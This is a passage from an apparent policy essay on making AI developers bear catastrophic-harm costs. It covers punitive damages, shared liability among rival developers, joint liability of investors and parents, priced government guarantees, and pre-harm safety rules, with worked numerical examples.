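So the proposal could almost completely correct the incentives of a rich developer, even for a disaster fifty times larger than everything it owns. The start-up would have about 45 times as much at stake as before, but that is still only 4% of the harm it risks. A small accident would bankrupt it, and beyond that point a larger award would not give it any more reason to be careful. Weil would therefore combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance.

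Courts would probably object to the size of these awards. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten times the victim's losses or more would be constitutional, and an award of $9.8 billion would be almost 2,000 times the loss. American courts also normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, but a developer can risk a catastrophe through ordinary carelessness. A legislature could change that requirement but not the constitutional limit.

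Someone would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and two honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100. The right award would be $980 million if the true chance were 1 in 100,000, but $98 billion, more than the developer has, if it were 1 in 1,000.

The $9.8 billion penalty would also give the developer a reason to hide small accidents. Even without such a penalty, OpenAI didn't report the Australian breach until the month after finding it. Courts could charge much less for accidents a developer reports itself and much more for those it conceals, but this would help only if concealed accidents were sometimes discovered. Some disasters may also come without a warning accident, in which case the developer would never pay.

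### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman proposes a system he calls shared residual liability. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. He models the system on the state funds that American insurers pay into when another insurer goes bankrupt.

In the example of the $10 billion accident, the start-up with $400 million spends $1 million on care and has a 0.5% chance of an accident. Its rivals would have to pay the $9.6 billion it couldn't cover, so their expected cost is $48 million. If the start-up spent $9 million on care, their expected cost would fall to $9.6 million. The extra care would leave the start-up $6.4 million worse off on average, so the rivals could pay it that much to take more care and still save $32 million.

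The rule gives the start-up's rivals a reason to intervene, though it leaves the start-up itself with no more to lose. The rivals also need a way to do so. A rival that provides the start-up's computing power could threaten to cut it off, and all of them could make it an offer like the one above. They might also develop safety tools together and give them away. Friedman thinks they have too little reason to do this now, because such tools are easy to copy and so hard to profit from. But a developer has no right to inspect a competitor's models, so AI developers would need something like the nuclear industry's institute, with a regulator behind it.

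Antitrust law could hinder rivals that agree on safety standards or press a newcomer to delay a release, because they may look like a cartel and sometimes would be one. An established developer that is partly liable for a newcomer's accidents would have a good excuse to keep it out of the market. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would plausibly survive under current law, but suggests that the statute include an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. An exemption would be safer if a government official had to approve each agreement, since developers should not be the ones to decide whether a newcomer is too dangerous.

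A developer might also take less care if its rivals will pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main solution is to make rivals pay only after the developer has used up its own money, so that the developer has as much to lose as it does today. He admits that this could be a mistake if the bankrupt developer was about to make an important safety breakthrough, or if a less scrupulous company would buy its technology. Alternatives include setting a fixed threshold for the rivals' payments, or treating those payments as a loan the developer must repay.

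Dividing the cost fairly among developers would be harder. Friedman suggests basing each developer's share on its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, its revenue from AI and the size of its models. These figures measure size rather than care, so a developer could lower its share by shrinking but not by doubling its safety testing. Test results from an independent laboratory would be a better basis.

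The pool would also be too small for a disaster as costly as the coronavirus pandemic. Foreign developers with no American assets could stay out of it, though they are among the companies that American developers would most want to watch. And the system depends on ordinary liability, as Friedman acknowledges, so the first developer's rivals owe nothing unless victims can establish that the first developer is liable.

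### Parents, investors and partners

Victims' lawyers already look for a defendant with money. When the Garcia family sued Character.AI, then a young company, they also sued Google, which had reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders. The family argued that Google had helped build the technology, and the judge allowed claims against Google to proceed as well. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several similar ones, so no court has decided whether Google was liable.

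How much victims gain by suing a start-up's richer partner depends on how the law divides the damages. Suppose a court awards $100 million and finds a start-up with $10 million in assets 80% responsible and its partner 20%. If each has to pay only its own share, the victims get $30 million. If the two are jointly and severally liable, meaning the victims can collect the whole amount from either, the start-up pays its $10 million and the partner pays the other $90 million.

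The Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill under which developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable. It would also cancel contracts in which a frontier developer passes its liability on to other businesses. Without that rule, a rich developer could make the small companies that build on its models promise to cover any claims, even though they might well be unable to pay.

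Joint liability gives the partner a strong reason to check the start-up's precautions before working with it. Google's engineers, for example, would judge those precautions far better than an insurer relying on a questionnaire. But joint liability also gives the partner a reason to avoid start-ups completely, as DuPont did with implant makers.

Economists have studied the same trade-off for banks that lend to polluters. Pitchford found in 1995 that making a lender fully liable can cause more accidents if the lender can't see how careful the borrower is. Suppose the start-up has $400 million and an investor is liable for the other $9.6 billion. The start-up will have nothing left after an accident, so the investor will charge it about $52 million in the years without one to cover the expected loss. That lowers what the start-up gains from avoiding an accident from $400 million to about $348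 million, so it cuts its spending on care from $1 million to $870,000. The investor has in effect sold the start-up insurance at a flat price, with the same result.

Boyer and Laffont's *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* (1997) finds that full liability for a bank works well if the bank has complete information about the firm it lends to. Otherwise, the best rule may be to make the bank pay only part of the damage. This suggests that the law should distinguish between investors in AI developers according to how much they can learn about the firm. A pension fund with a 0.1% stake can't tell whether a model is safe. A company that owns the developer, appoints its directors and runs its models in its own data centres can find out and insist on changes, so making it liable would be more likely to prevent accidents.

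In American law, the Bestfoods decision that Akey and Appel studied protects a parent company from liability if it exercises only normal oversight of its subsidiary. A statute could instead make the parent of a frontier developer liable for harm the developer causes to third parties, regardless of how the parent had arranged its subsidiaries. This would have no effect on an independent start-up, which has no parent, but would matter a great deal for a developer like xAI if SpaceX has kept it as a separate company.

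### A government guarantee with a price

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), written before Trout's work on insurance mandates, proposes that the government promise to cover catastrophes that private insurers won't. Developers would have to pay an annual fee for this coverage, based on how dangerous their models are.

The fee affects even a developer that could never pay for a disaster, because it is due before any disaster happens. If the government could see how careful the developer was, the fee would work like a fair insurance premium, and even the start-up with $400 million would take full care. The government, however, can cover losses that would bankrupt any insurer.

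Nobody has the data to calculate such a fee. Trout would survey experts, including people at the developers themselves, and reward honest answers using a method called the Bayesian truth serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the other experts will say. An answer earns more when it is more common than the experts as a group predicted. In theory this makes honesty the best strategy, even though nobody can check the answers against the truth. For example, an engineer who knows about a serious flaw should expect more colleagues to know about it than outsiders would guess, and therefore expect to earn more by reporting it.

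The survey might not work as well with experts who have millions of dollars at stake. A developer's staff would save their company far more by lowering its fee than they could earn from the survey, and colleagues could agree on their answers in advance. If all the experts misunderstood a risk in the same way, the survey would also reward them for agreeing. Regulators could limit the first problem by giving a developer's staff no say in its fee, but that would mean ignoring the people who know its models best.

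Trout would spend the fees on safety research, using developers' contributions to decide which projects to support. The government would top up each project so that its total equalled the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project that received $1 million from each of five developers would end up with $25 million, while one that received $5 million from a single developer would get only that $5 million. The method favours research that many developers find useful, which a developer is least likely to pay for alone.

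If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage in a year, the fair fee would be about $100 million, over three times Mistral's revenue in 2025. Like a capital rule, this fee would keep a small developer out of the market, but it would do so because the model was dangerous, not simply because the firm was poor. A safer model would lower the firm's fee. However, the government could be tempted to set fees too low to protect national companies, which would leave taxpayers subsidising the risk.

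### Safety rules that apply before any harm

A government can also require specific precautions and punish developers that don't take them, even if no one has been hurt. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares this approach with liability on four points. Liability works better when firms know more than regulators about their risks and precautions. It also costs less to run, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to inspect careful firms too. Safety rules work better when firms couldn't pay for the harm they might do, or when they might escape being sued.

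Both arguments for safety rules apply strongly to AI. But developers know far more about their models than regulators do, and the technology changes faster than governments write rules. Friedman gives the example of a rule covering only models above a certain size, which would soon miss smaller models that had become just as dangerous.

The threat of a fine can deter a firm when the threat of damages doesn't, because the fine can be small enough for the firm to pay. The start-up with $400 million comes out $6.4 million ahead by spending $1 million on care instead of $9 million. If an inspector has a one in five chance of catching it and can fine it $40 million, the expected fine for carelessness is $8 million, so the start-up will take proper care. The $40 million fine is a tenth of what the firm owns, whereas damages after an accident would be $10 billion.

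This works only if the regulator knows that $9 million is the right amount. If a second developer's product could do at most $400 million of damage, that developer should spend $1 million on care, and a rule that made it spend $9 million would waste $6.4 million. Shavell's other 1984 article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that combining liability and regulation can be best, with a safety standard lower than the one a government would choose without liability law.

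If the government required every developer in the example to spend at least $4 million on safety, the start-up with the dangerous product would raise its spending from $1 million to $4 million, and the total cost to everyone would fall from $51 million to $24 million. A rich developer with the same product would still spend $9 million, because it could be sued for the full $10 billion. The developer with the safer product would waste only $1.8 million.

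The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet safety standards, and allow the Commerce Secretary to block a release. Developers would face civil penalties for violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring a licence before any advanced model could be released, but it would leave testing to independent organisations. Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations and would set no binding federal safety standards.

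Outside testing could also strengthen liability. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes a plan that the Massachusetts Senate passed in July. Independent evaluators would examine leading developers' models at least every 120 days for the potential to kill or seriously injure 50 people or do $1 billion of damage, and the results would be public. The state couldn't use the results to stop a release. But a developer that ignored a published warning would struggle to convince a court later that it had been careful, and it couldn't prevent such evidence by choosing not to test. OpenAI opposes the plan, arguing that the reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. Anthropic supports it.

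### Whom the safety laws leave out

If safety rules matter most for firms that can't pay damages, a law that exempts small firms needs a good reason. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers only developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Its most demanding duty, to publish and follow a safety framework, applies only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same revenue threshold. Illinois now also requires an annual outside audit, which mainly checks whether developers follow their own guidelines.

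Counting affiliates' revenue sensibly stops a rich company from avoiding the law by setting up a small subsidiary. The revenue threshold is harder to defend, because it would exempt Mistral from the framework duty unless the company's revenue had grown about seventeenfold since 2025. The duty of care that three senators were discussing in September would be narrower still. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would apply only to the most advanced models, which in the United States meant those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

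In the example of the $10 billion accident, requiring the start-up with $400 million to spend $9 million on care makes society $32 million better off. The same rule achieves nothing if it applies only to firms with $10 billion, because liability already makes them spend that much. Liability deters real frontier developers less well, since even the richest couldn't pay for the worst disasters, so rules for large developers are still worth having. The same reasoning supports covering small developers too.

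There are two reasonable arguments for exemptions. A small developer's models are often less dangerous, and paperwork that takes up very little of Google's time could take up much of a start-up's. The first argument is a reason to exempt models below a certain level of danger, whoever makes them. California's computing threshold is an imperfect attempt to do this.

The second argument can justify simpler paperwork or public help with the cost, but not leaving a dangerous model untested. If an outside test cost $2 million and led the start-up in the example to take proper care, the government could pay the whole bill and society would still be $30 million better off. California's penalties would also need to change. The maximum is $1 million per violation, less than the $6.4 million the start-up saves by being careless, so a single penalty wouldn't remove the incentive even if the state were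 certain to catch it.
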